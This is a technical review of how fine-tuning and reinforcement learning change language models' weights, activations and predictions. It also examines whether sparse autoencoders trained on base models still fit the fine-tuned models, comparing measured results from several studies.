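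Two engineering papers from 2026 measured how many weights change in a single training step. The goal was to save bandwidth by sending only the changed weights from the machines that train a model to the machines that generate its replies. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the optimiser kept a float32 copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct so that small steps could accumulate, but more than 99.4% of the weights were still unchanged at each step after conversion to bfloat16. *SparseRL-Sync* reports about the same for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B under asynchronous reinforcement learning, and attributes the sparsity to the conversion. In a format with finer spacing, 2.4% of the weights changed at an update, compared with about 0.6% in bfloat16.

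These per-step figures can't be compared with the figures for whole runs. If each update changed a fresh random 0.6% of the weights, only about 0.2% would remain untouched after 1,000 updates. Far more remain untouched in practice, partly because updates repeatedly change the same weights.

Zhu and colleagues think that rounding is only part of the explanation, because common training software accumulates updates in float32, so small steps are not lost during training. However, saving the model in bfloat16 can still erase small accumulated changes, as the 2026 experiment with a float32 copy illustrates.

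They also argue that the visible changes land in consistent places. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For the matrices they examined in the 13th block, the overlap between two runs' changed weights (the number changed in both, divided by the number changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 for random placement. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues found that when two runs differed only in random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

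Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. If training changed every weight by the same small amount, only the smaller weights would show a change after rounding, and they would be the same ones in every run. A better baseline would compare only weights of similar size. The same problem affects the claim that reinforcement learning avoids "principal" weights, meaning the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, because large entries need larger updates before a change becomes visible.

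Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning runs that trained different groups of weights, so their evidence doesn't depend on which stored values changed. Training only the principal weights gave the worst training results, while training only small, non-principal weights closely tracked the full run. This suggests that the two groups play different roles in training. It doesn't show that the unchanged majority received no updates, and raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

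Rounding seems to explain why so many weights are *exactly* unchanged, but not why reinforcement learning makes smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning. The training data explains part of that difference. Mukherjee and colleagues found 91% of weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, but only about 7% unchanged after DPO on data unlike the model's own output. Penalising divergence from the original model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with the penalty, 68.8% without). Learning rates also differ between public checkpoints, so unless a comparison matches them, part of the gap may come from the learning rate rather than the method.

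### LoRA adds new directions

Counting changed weights is uninformative for LoRA, because the product BA alters nearly every entry of W. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) instead decomposes each weight matrix before and after training and compares the singular vectors with the largest singular values. After LoRA, some of these vectors resemble none of the original ones. The paper calls them *intruder dimensions*. They grow and change direction as training continues, and four variants of LoRA also produce them. Fully fine-tuned models don't have them, and neither does a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths with LoRA at rank 2,048.

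Suppose the largest singular values of a weight matrix W are 5, 4 and 3, and LoRA adds a rank-one matrix with singular value 6, at right angles to all of W's directions. The new direction then has the largest singular value. Full fine-tuning could spread a change of the same total squared size, 36, evenly over 4,096 directions. Each would have a singular value of about 0.09, far too small to displace the original top three.

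These two changes also affect activations differently. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by ΔW·x. The evenly spread change always moves the output by 0.09 times the length of x, while the rank-one change moves it by between zero and 6 times the length of x, depending on the direction of x. So the distance between two sets of weights does not determine how far the representations drift.

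### Why late layers seem to change most

In 2020, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi, Pavlick and Tenney studied where fine-tuning changes BERT, using probes, similarity comparisons and experiments that removed or restored layers. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers, although training on dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words) changed much more of the model.

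In more recent work, Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread about evenly over the layers of two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Dalton, however, measured activations at three layers of Olmo-3-7B and found the largest change in the latest one, and δ also grows with depth in the LoRA fine-tunes discussed later in this report. These findings are compatible because activation differences build up along the residual stream.

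Let uₗ be everything that layer l of the base model adds to the stream, and u′ₗ the same for the fine-tuned model. Then

δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + [u′ₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − uₗ(h′ₗ₋₁)] + [uₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − uₗ(hₗ₋₁)].

The term δₗ₋₁ is the difference carried over from the layers below. The first bracket compares the new and old layers on the same input, so it measures the contribution of the layer's new weights. The second bracket measures how the old layer's output changes when its input changes.

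Suppose every layer's own weights contribute a change of length 1, and ignore the responses. If all these changes point the same way, δ has length 6 after six layers and 24 after twenty-four. If they are all at right angles to each other, its lengths are √6 ≈ 2.4 and √24 ≈ 4.9. In both cases, δ is longest after the last layer, although fine-tuning altered every layer equally.

Dividing by the length of h only partly corrects for this. If the base model's layers each add a vector of equal length at right angles to the others, the length of h grows with the square root of depth. If fine-tuning changes each of those vectors by an equal amount, the ratio ‖δ‖/‖h‖ stays flat when the changes are at right angles to one another, but doubles between layers 6 and 24 when they share a direction. A ratio that rises with depth can mean that the later layers changed more, that small changes in all layers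 add up in the same direction, or that later layers amplify an early change.

Swapping layers between the two models can tell these apart.

1. Take the base model and replace the weights of one layer with the fine-tuned model's.
2. Run the same text through the original and the hybrid, and measure δ at a late layer, along with the divergence between their predictions.
3. Repeat for every layer.
4. Do the reverse, restoring one base layer at a time in the fine-tuned model.

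If layer 5 is responsible for a difference in later layers, inserting only the fine-tuned layer 5 into the original model should reproduce much of that difference, and restoring the original layer 5 in the fine-tuned model should remove much of it. If all layers contribute equally, each swap should have a modest effect. Swapping blocks of layers also helps, since two changed layers may have an effect only in combination. As with activation patching, a large effect in one direction needs confirming in the other.

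Measuring the first bracket in the equation takes less computation. A researcher can save the fine-tuned model's input to layer l, run both versions of the layer on it, and subtract one output from the other. This shows where the computation changed, but not whether the change affects the answer. The weight counts of Mukherjee and colleagues and the activation measurements of Dalton include neither test, so they leave open whether fine-tuning changes current models mainly near the top, as it seemed to in BERT.

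### A carry in written arithmetic

Dalton also measured how the change varies between tokens and between training stages, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. All three checkpoints process the same written solutions to addition problems. The change is measured as ‖δ‖/‖h‖, in percent, where h comes from the earlier of the two checkpoints compared.

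Dalton took 30 statements from 23 problems in which a carry enters a sum, such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10". Dalton recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 23, focusing on the token just before the carry (here "+"), the token just before the result ("="), and the last tokens of the statement and of its neighbours. The change was largest at layer 23, just before the carry, both from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and from DPO to reinforcement learning. The DPO stage changed the activations much more than the reinforcement learning stage did. Dalton gives the percentages only in a chart.

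The peak before the carry is consistent with post-training changing how the model handles carries, but this sample can't establish that. Dalton chose the 30 statements because hiding them from the model strongly affected its predictions, so they aren't typical of the written solutions. Other kinds of text may show a different pattern, and a later section covers why chat models in particular would change at template tokens and early in a reply.

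The size of the change was also a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. When the checkpoints wrote out their reasoning, they answered 84.1% of problems correctly after supervised fine-tuning, 80.8% after DPO and 93.1% after reinforcement learning. DPO made the larger change, but accuracy fell slightly after it and rose substantially after reinforcement learning. Each figure covers only problems where that checkpoint finished its answers, so the sets of problems differ somewhat.

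Dalton's second measurement suggests that even the most altered activations keep much of their old format. The Jacobian Lens, or J-Lens, estimates which token an intermediate activation would lead the model to write by mapping the activation into the coordinates of the final layer. The map is fitted on the pretrained model. Dalton applied it at layer 23 just before the carry and decoded the result with the pretrained model's output weights. For all three checkpoints, the carry that actually came next had a median rank of 1.5 to 2 in the full vocabulary. When the result was decoded with each checkpoint's own output weights instead, the median ranks were 1,136, then 33,643, then 49,591.

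The carry therefore remained easy to read in the pretrained model's coordinates at the position where the activations had changed most. The poor ranks from the newer output weights show that an old map can fit badly with new output weights, and are not evidence that the newer checkpoints had lost the carry. Anyone who reuses an interpretability tool on only part of a changed model risks the same mismatch.

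The comparison between stages also can't isolate the effect of the training method, because each stage used different data and possibly a different number of steps and learning rate. Any of these differences could explain the smaller change in the last stage.

### Does reinforcement learning drift less?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. They used supervised fine-tuning for two copies, training one on correct solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B in its long "thinking" mode and the other on correct solutions from its shorter mode. They trained the third copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

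All three models improved at maths. On four tests that require little reasoning, including tests of following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after reinforcement learning. It fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after fine-tuning on the thinking solutions and to 29.0% after fine-tuning on the short ones.

Huan and colleagues measured drift with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At each layer, they computed the average position of the activations along the top two directions. They then averaged those positions over layers and reported how far the result was from the base model's.

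| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning | Accuracy on the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| Supervised, thinking solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| Supervised, short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning produces the smallest shift in every column, but the size of the shift does not explain the lost abilities. On the tests that require little reasoning, the reinforcement learning model and the thinking-trained model shifted by almost the same amount, yet their accuracies differ by 32 points. The model trained on short solutions shifted three times as much as the thinking-trained model and was more accurate.

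This isn't very surprising given how the measure works. Averaging over tokens and layers lets movements in opposite directions cancel, and measuring along only two directions can miss most of a change. A few very large coordinates can dominate both the average and the two directions. The definition also doesn't make clear whether the two models share one set of axes. If Huan and colleagues fitted the axes separately for each model, part of the measured shift could come from differences between the axes.

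The differences in output are clearer. On a set of maths problems, the divergence from the base model's predictions was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after fine-tuning on short solutions. On instructions unrelated to maths, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. Huan and colleagues also had each fine-tuned model write replies, and checked how far down the base model ranked each chosen token. The average drop in rank was about 1 for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for fine-tuning on short solutions. For a request to write a resignation email, 14 tokens shifted in rank in the reply from the reinforcement learning model and 158 in the reply from the model fine-tuned on short solutions, but raw counts like these tend to be lower for shorter replies.

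The weights of these models fit the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3% of the stored weights were unchanged in the reinforcement learning version, compared with 18.8% in the thinking-trained version.

The whole comparison is open to objection because the training text differed along with the method. The supervised copies had to imitate another model's style, while the third learned from its own attempts. To separate these factors, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and compared models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. Models trained with reinforcement learning lost almost no accuracy on unrelated tests, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal, especially in maths.

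They then compared four training objectives on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one objective penalised wrong answers and the other used only right ones. Both objectives that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, even the one that didn't penalise wrong answers. This is evidence against the view of Lai and colleagues, cited in the paper, that learning from wrong answers is what protects old abilities.

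A simple case shows why a model's own answers keep it close to where it started. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, with the other 0.75 on wrong answers. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers preserves the 4:1 ratio, so the target is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Its divergence from the original is

0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

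No other always-correct distribution has a smaller divergence. A teacher who always answers B produces a target with a divergence of log 20 ≈ 3.00. Both targets are perfectly accurate, but matching the second requires the model to abandon its preferred answer for no gain in accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct distribution with the smallest divergence.

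To test whether this closeness matters, they built a small image classifier in which several answers count as correct, so that they could calculate the closest perfect solution exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model. The advantage therefore comes from the distribution the model learns, so a developer could get it with either method.

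The classifier also made it possible to compare candidate predictors of forgetting directly. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Divergence of predictions on the new task, KL(base‖fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| The same with the models reversed, KL(fine-tuned‖base) | 0.93 |
| Activation change (two measures of length) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
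| Weight change (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Activations drifted, but the same amount of drift could accompany different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training objective. This agrees with the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, where penalizing changes in predictions protected old facts but penalizing weight movement did not.

The predictor fits the language models much less well than the small classifier, with an R² of 0.71 compared with 0.96. The proof also concerns KL(fine-tuned‖base), while the best predictor is KL(base‖fine-tuned). In the example above, KL(base‖fine-tuned) is infinite for both targets because each gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so it can't distinguish between them. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but the proof still supports only the general idea, not the exact measure. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why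 larger divergences damage old abilities, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning on text the model didn't generate, most clearly in its predictions and weights. The evidence about activations is weaker, because Huan and colleagues used a measure that misses much of the change and Dalton compared training stages that used different data. A stronger test would train models with both methods to the same accuracy on the new task and compare ‖δ‖/‖h‖ token by token. It would also include a supervised run on the model's own correct answers.

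### Measured sizes

The table collects results for activations, predictions and weights. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning and "RL" for reinforcement learning.

| Source | Model and training | Layer | Text | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* | Qwen 2.5-1.5B, SFT on new facts | 14 of 28 | Last token of familiar place names | Average of 1 − cosine | About 11% |
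| The same | The same, with self-distillation | 14 of 28 | The same | The same | About 5% |
| Dalton | Olmo-3-7B, SFT to DPO, and DPO to RL | 7, 15, 23 | Statements that use a carry | ‖δ‖/‖h‖ | Much larger for SFT to DPO |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, RL | Average of all | Maths problems | Shift along two principal directions | 8.5 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT on thinking solutions | Average of all | Maths problems | The same | 19.2 |
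| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, RL | Output | Maths problems | Divergence of predictions | 0.084 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT on short solutions | Output | Maths problems | The same | 0.372 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, RL | All weights | None | Share of stored weights unchanged | 68.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT on thinking solutions | All weights | None | The same | 18.8% |
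| *SparseRL-Sync* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one asynchronous RL update | All weights | None | The same | 99.4% |

Direct comparisons are safe only between rows that share a source and a measure. The cosine figures for Qwen 2.5-1.5B could be converted and compared with Dalton's ratios, but the models, tokens and amounts of training would still differ. The shifts of 8.5 and 19.2 are distances in the units of one model's activations, so they can't be compared with distances in another model. The 99.4% from *SparseRL-Sync* is for a single update, so it can't be compared with the 68.3% that remained after a whole training run.

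## Do sparse autoencoders trained before fine-tuning still work afterwards?

An SAE trained before fine-tuning stays the same while the model's activations change, so it may no longer fit them. The size of the drift does not determine how well the SAE fits, as the toy example in the first section showed. Researchers therefore test the old SAE directly by using it to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. If it does about as well as an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model, they say that it *transfers*.

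### Three pairs of base and chat models

In 2024, for each of three pairs of base and chat models, Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary on the base model and one on the chat model, both at the same middle layer of the residual stream. They used text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. The table shows how well each dictionary reconstructs the chat model's activations on Pile text, excluding a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors.

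| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 30.8% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Base model | 126 | 39.1% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 23.9% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 18 | 40.8% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat model | 60 | 20.9% | 0.06 |
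| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base model | 219 | 1,599% | 6.99 |

For Mistral, splicing in the base dictionary raised the loss by almost the same amount as splicing in the chat dictionary. Kissane and colleagues took this, together with the Qwen result, as suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. They also thought people could probably use base dictionaries to interpret and steer chat models.

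Unexplained variance, however, rose from 31% to 39% for Mistral and from 24% to 41% for Qwen. The claim that the dictionaries fit about equally well therefore holds for the loss but not for the reconstruction.

On Qwen, the base dictionary misses more of the variance than the chat dictionary but raises the loss less, probably because chat-tuning made the model worse at predicting the Pile. Without a dictionary, the loss was 2.29 for the base model and 2.99 for the chat model. A reconstruction that drops some of what chat-tuning added could push the chat model back towards the base model, which would offset part of the rise in loss from reconstruction errors. Results on the chat model's own replies fit this explanation, since the base dictionary raised the loss there by more than the chat dictionary did (0.69 compared with 0.58). A small rise in loss on web text is therefore weak evidence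 that a dictionary is faithful to the fine-tuned model. A better measure would be how far the chat model's predictions diverge from its original ones when the reconstruction is spliced in.

On about 50 replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.33 and the chat dictionary by 0.30. Both left close to half the variance unexplained, so each fitted these replies worse than it fitted text from the Pile. This isn't surprising, since neither was trained on chat text.

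Transfer clearly failed on Gemma v1 2B. The unexplained variance was 1,599%, which means the squared error was 16 times what the dictionary would have produced by always guessing the mean activation. Transfer in the other direction was even worse. The chat dictionary activated nearly 7,000 of its 32,768 latents on a typical token from the base model. Kissane and colleagues attributed the failure to the weights, which differed more between the two Gemma models than is usual between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

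The problem does not affect every Gemma model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of dictionaries for Gemma 2, tested its base-model dictionaries on 1,024 replies generated by the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. The rise in loss was almost as small as with dictionaries trained on the chat model. This is a stricter test than loss on the Pile because the chat model wrote the text, so making it behave more like the base model would worsen its predictions.

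The base dictionaries again did less well on unexplained variance than on loss. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate, and also adds some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. A base dictionary would miss the added features, which would increase the unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss. The comparison dictionaries may also have set a low standard, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting, not on real conversations.

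### Extreme tokens and cheap retraining

Kissane and colleagues left out at most 0.22% of the tokens in any of the six models. Most of those were start-of-text tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 53% of the omitted tokens were start-of-text tokens and 46% were newlines. Other researchers found massive activations at these kinds of positions.

These tokens are rare but have a large effect on the averages. Including them raised the base dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral-7B-Instruct from 1,327 to 724,350. The increase in loss caused by the splice changed much less, from 0.10 to 0.14, but for the smaller Qwen model it went from 0.24 to 0.70. Anyone who applies an old dictionary to every token, for instance to monitor a model in use, can't discard the tokens it fails on.

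Kissane and colleagues repaired the Mistral dictionary by continuing its training on 5 million activations from the chat model, whereas training a dictionary from scratch took 800 million. With the extreme tokens included, the repaired dictionary left 34.6% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.11, compared with 30.6% and 0.08 for the one trained from scratch. For Qwen, continued training on 2.5 million activations reduced the unexplained variance to 25.8%, compared with 23.8% for a dictionary trained from scratch. Kissane and colleagues did not try to repair the Gemma v1 dictionary, so it is unclear whether a short round of training also works after a large change.

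They also did not check whether people could still interpret the repaired latents. Given what Gupte and colleagues later found about retrained latents, labels written before the repair would need at least a spot check.

### Models fine-tuned for maths and code

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project report from an AI safety course, covers two models fine-tuned for specific tasks rather than for chat. One is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems (MetaMath-Mistral-7B), and the other is Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. Fine-tuning updated all the weights in both. The project used public dictionaries trained on the base models, at layer 8 for Mistral and layer 6 for Gemma, and about 256,000 tokens of the dictionaries' training text.

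| Measure | Mistral-7B, maths | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between base and fine-tuned activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Active latents per token, before and after | 83, 90 | 54, 85 |
| Unexplained variance, before and after | 32%, 42% | 3%, 1,127% |
| Rise in loss from splicing, before and after | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.51, 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations across the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

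The pattern matches the earlier results, in which the Mistral dictionary's effect on the loss barely changed while its unexplained variance rose by 10 percentage points, and the Gemma dictionary failed. If the lengths of the activations did not change, the cosines correspond to a typical δ of about 27% of the activation's length for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. Cosine similarity might therefore predict, with little compute, whether a dictionary will transfer, but two models are too few to establish that.

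The Gemma result is also weak evidence about the effect of training on code, because the Python model started from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, while the dictionary came from the version before instruction-tuning. Instruction-tuning could have caused most of the damage, and Kissane and colleagues had already found a failure at that stage.

The last row of the table compares individual latents between the two models. The researchers recorded the activations of about 1,000 latents on every token in both models, then correlated the two series for each latent. A high correlation means that the latent still responds to the same text. In the Mistral pair, most latents had correlations between 0.9 and 1. In the Gemma pair, about 10% still had correlations above 0.8, even though the dictionary as a whole no longer reconstructed anything useful. Some latents' labels may therefore still be accurate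 even when the dictionary fails to transfer. Nobody checked this by reading the text on which those latents fire, and the researchers warn that the 10% could be noise.

A second test in the project compared the output tokens that each latent promotes in the two models and found an average similarity of 0.95 even for Gemma. This result is uninformative because the latent's direction comes from the same dictionary in both cases, so the comparison only measures how much the model's output weights changed. The researchers noticed the problem and added a correction.

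Nearly half of the Gemma dictionary's latents never fired on the base model's activations in the sample, but almost all of them fired at least once on the fine-tuned model's. Their activations were weak, no higher than 1.1 in a sample of 100 such latents. This could happen if fine-tuning shifted the activations in a direction shared by many tokens, so that these latents barely passed their thresholds. The new firing doesn't imply that the model had started to use thousands of dormant concepts.

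All of these tests used the text that the sparse autoencoder was trained on. People mostly use a maths model for maths, where fine-tuning may have changed the activations more, so the figures could overstate how well the autoencoder works in normal use.

### Is it the model or the text?

A base dictionary may fit chat activations badly because of the fine-tuning or because its training data contained few conversations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They studied base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each base model, they trained dictionaries at an early, a middle and a late layer, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the model. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, used TopK to keep 100 of them per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. They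 then measured unexplained variance in three steps.

1. Run the base model on web text, which is what the dictionary was trained for.
2. Run the base model on real chat conversations. This changes the text but not the model.
3. Run the chat model on the same kind of conversations. This changes the model but not the text.

The second step added about 5 percentage points of unexplained variance and the third added 2 to 3 more, so unfamiliar text increased the unexplained variance about twice as much as fine-tuning did. A developer who wants a dictionary for a chat model might therefore gain more by including conversations in the dictionary's training text than by switching to the chat model's activations.

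Both Qwen2.5 models were exceptions, with very little loss of quality at either step. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's developers had already included a lot of conversation in pretraining, though they did not test this. It would explain the small loss at both steps, because the model the dictionary was trained on would already have learned from chat text, and chat-tuning would change it less.

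Dictionaries trained on the chat models with conversations served as a standard for the best achievable fit. The transferred dictionaries were about 9 points worse. That gap reflects the difference in training text as well as the difference in model, so it does not measure the loss caused by fine-tuning alone. The chat dictionaries were also trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base dictionaries, and would probably have done better with more. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations would have made a cleaner comparison.

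Changing the model added 2 to 3 points, less than in the earlier studies. Kissane and colleagues found that, on web text, switching from the base to the chat model added 7 points for Mistral-7B and 15 for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The studies used different types of dictionary, models and text, any of which could explain the gap. Galichin and colleagues measured the effect of changing the model only on conversations, so it may have been larger or smaller on web text.

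Judging how much 2 or 3 points matter also requires a comparison with other changes to a model's weights, such as *pruning*. Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computing resources it needs, and involves no new training data. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies public Gemma dictionaries to pruned models. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest 30% of weights raised the unexplained variance from 26.7% to 36.9%. Removing the same share with Wanda, a pruning method that also considers the size of each weight's inputs, raised it only to 28.3%.

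Pruning can increase the unexplained variance by 2 or 10 points without teaching the model anything. An increase of this size after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the model has learned new concepts, because a general disturbance of the weights can also cause it.

For Gemma 3 1B, the same paper reports unexplained variance of only 1.1% before pruning and 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights. Such accurate reconstruction of ordinary activations from about 11 active latents would be surprising. A few very large coordinates, which Owen and colleagues found in Gemma models, may account for most of the variance and be easy to reconstruct. If so, the low figures would be weak evidence of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the rest of the activation.

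### Similar activations or reused directions?

Kissane and colleagues argued that the dictionary still works after fine-tuning because the activations have barely changed. Galichin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. They propose that the old directions remain useful but begin to activate on different text or with different strength, which they call *feature drift*.

They ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model. In the median model, the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.9 means δ is about 45% as long as h. They argue that similarity between the activations can't explain why the dictionary fits these tokens, and they calculated two ratios for them.

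The *explained ratio* compares the reconstruction error with the size of the change. If ĥ′ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation h′, then

ER = ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² / ‖h′ − h‖².

A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. In the toy example, the ratio is 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 for the move that the latents captured and 2.25 for the move that they missed. Galichin and colleagues found ratios from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers.

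The *intersection ratio* compares the sets of latents that fire. If F is the set active on h, and F′ the set active on h′, then

IR = |F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|,

the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, a ratio of 0.1 means that the two sets share about 18 latents, and a ratio of 0.5 means that they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary describes the changed activations well and does so with different latents.

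The way the tokens were selected weakens the first half of this argument. The test divides the dictionary's squared error by the squared change in the activation, and choosing tokens with a low cosine between their activations before and after fine-tuning guarantees that this change is large. Suppose the squared error is always 10% of the activation's squared length. For equal-length activations with a cosine of 0.9, the squared change is 20% of the squared length, so the ratio is 0.5. At a cosine of 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. At 0.98, typical of a token whose activation hardly changed, it is 2.5. The dictionary would therefore pass the test on the selected tokens and fail it on the others, even though its error is the same on both.

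Replacing h with the base model's activation for an unrelated word would usually increase the denominator and lower the ratio, even though the dictionary and the chat model would be unchanged. A low ratio does show that the dictionary isn't just reproducing the base model's activation, but reporting the unexplained variance for the selected tokens alongside that for the remaining tokens would be more informative. The good average fit reported for the six models doesn't provide this comparison, because it covers all tokens and because the step with the chat model used conversations instead of web text.

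Galichin and colleagues report no baseline for the intersection ratio. TopK keeps the 100 highest scores out of 65,536, and the latent in 100th place may beat the one in 101st by a tiny margin, so even a small disturbance can change which latents are kept. One could measure this effect by recounting the shared latents after adding a random vector as long as δ, or the δ from a different token, to each base activation. If the overlap were about as low as after fine-tuning, the ratio would only show that the set of active latents is sensitive to large changes.

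The ratio also gives a latent that barely fires the same weight as the strongest one. Weighting latents by activation strength could give a different result, and may have done so in the maths-tuned Mistral model, where the average latent's activations had a correlation of 0.96 between the two versions. But that figure covers all tokens, not just the ones that changed most.

Both explanations could be partly right. At least 83% of tokens in the median model had a cosine of 0.9 or higher, so similarity could account for most of the average fit, while reused directions help on the other tokens. Plotting each token's reconstruction error against its cosine would test this directly. The error should grow as the cosine falls if transfer depends on similarity, but stay roughly flat if the old directions are sufficient however the activation changes.

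The Gemma v1 2B result seems to support the similarity explanation, since the old dictionary stopped working when the model had changed a lot. But the dictionary could also have failed because the design that Kissane and colleagues used puts no limit on how many latents fire. One large shift shared by all tokens could switch on hundreds of latents at once and ruin the reconstruction, even if the model's features had kept their directions. TopK dictionaries can't fail this way, so it would be worth repeating the Gemma v1 test with one.

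Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the old latents affect behaviour, using the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B's refusals of harmful requests. Some of the base dictionary's latents began to fire on these requests after chat-tuning, and experiments indicated that they contribute to refusal. Few of them were among the latents that responded most to harmful requests in the base model. This difference may partly reflect the prompt format, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model received plain text. The result is good evidence that a base dictionary can identify directions that matter in a chat model, but it does not show whether refusal reuses an old feature or is a new one that old latents partly describe.

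### What the public releases report

Researchers already rely on sparse autoencoders trained before fine-tuning to study fine-tuned models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model of GPT-4o using pretraining documents. The researchers used it to study conversations with post-trained versions of the model.

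Most people doing similar work on open models will use public dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, with dictionaries for both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The chat dictionaries start as copies of the pretrained ones and then continue training on replies that the chat models generated to prompts from public datasets (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). This extends Kissane and colleagues' proposed repair to a whole family of models and fixes the lack of real conversations in the first Gemma Scope.

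McDougall and colleagues say that this approach speeds up training and makes the base and chat dictionaries directly comparable. They cite earlier work for the claim that base dictionaries keep their reconstruction quality and interpretability when transferred to chat models. Their own evaluation gives no figures for a base dictionary applied unchanged to a chat model, so the release shows how to avoid relying on transfer but doesn't measure how well it works for Gemma 3.

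*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries for six base models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series and for the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B. The description of their training includes no test on the matching chat models. When training the dictionaries, the team removed activations with extreme lengths, most of them at the first token of a text, so they will probably have trouble with the same tokens as in 2024.

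The Qwen Team also use the dictionaries during fine-tuning, in one case penalizing latents tied to a particular language to stop a model from switching languages mid-reply. This assumes that the latents keep their meaning while the weights change. If the model switches languages less often afterwards, the penalty worked, but the latents could still have drifted. Comparing their activations on a fixed set of texts before and after training would help to check whether they have.

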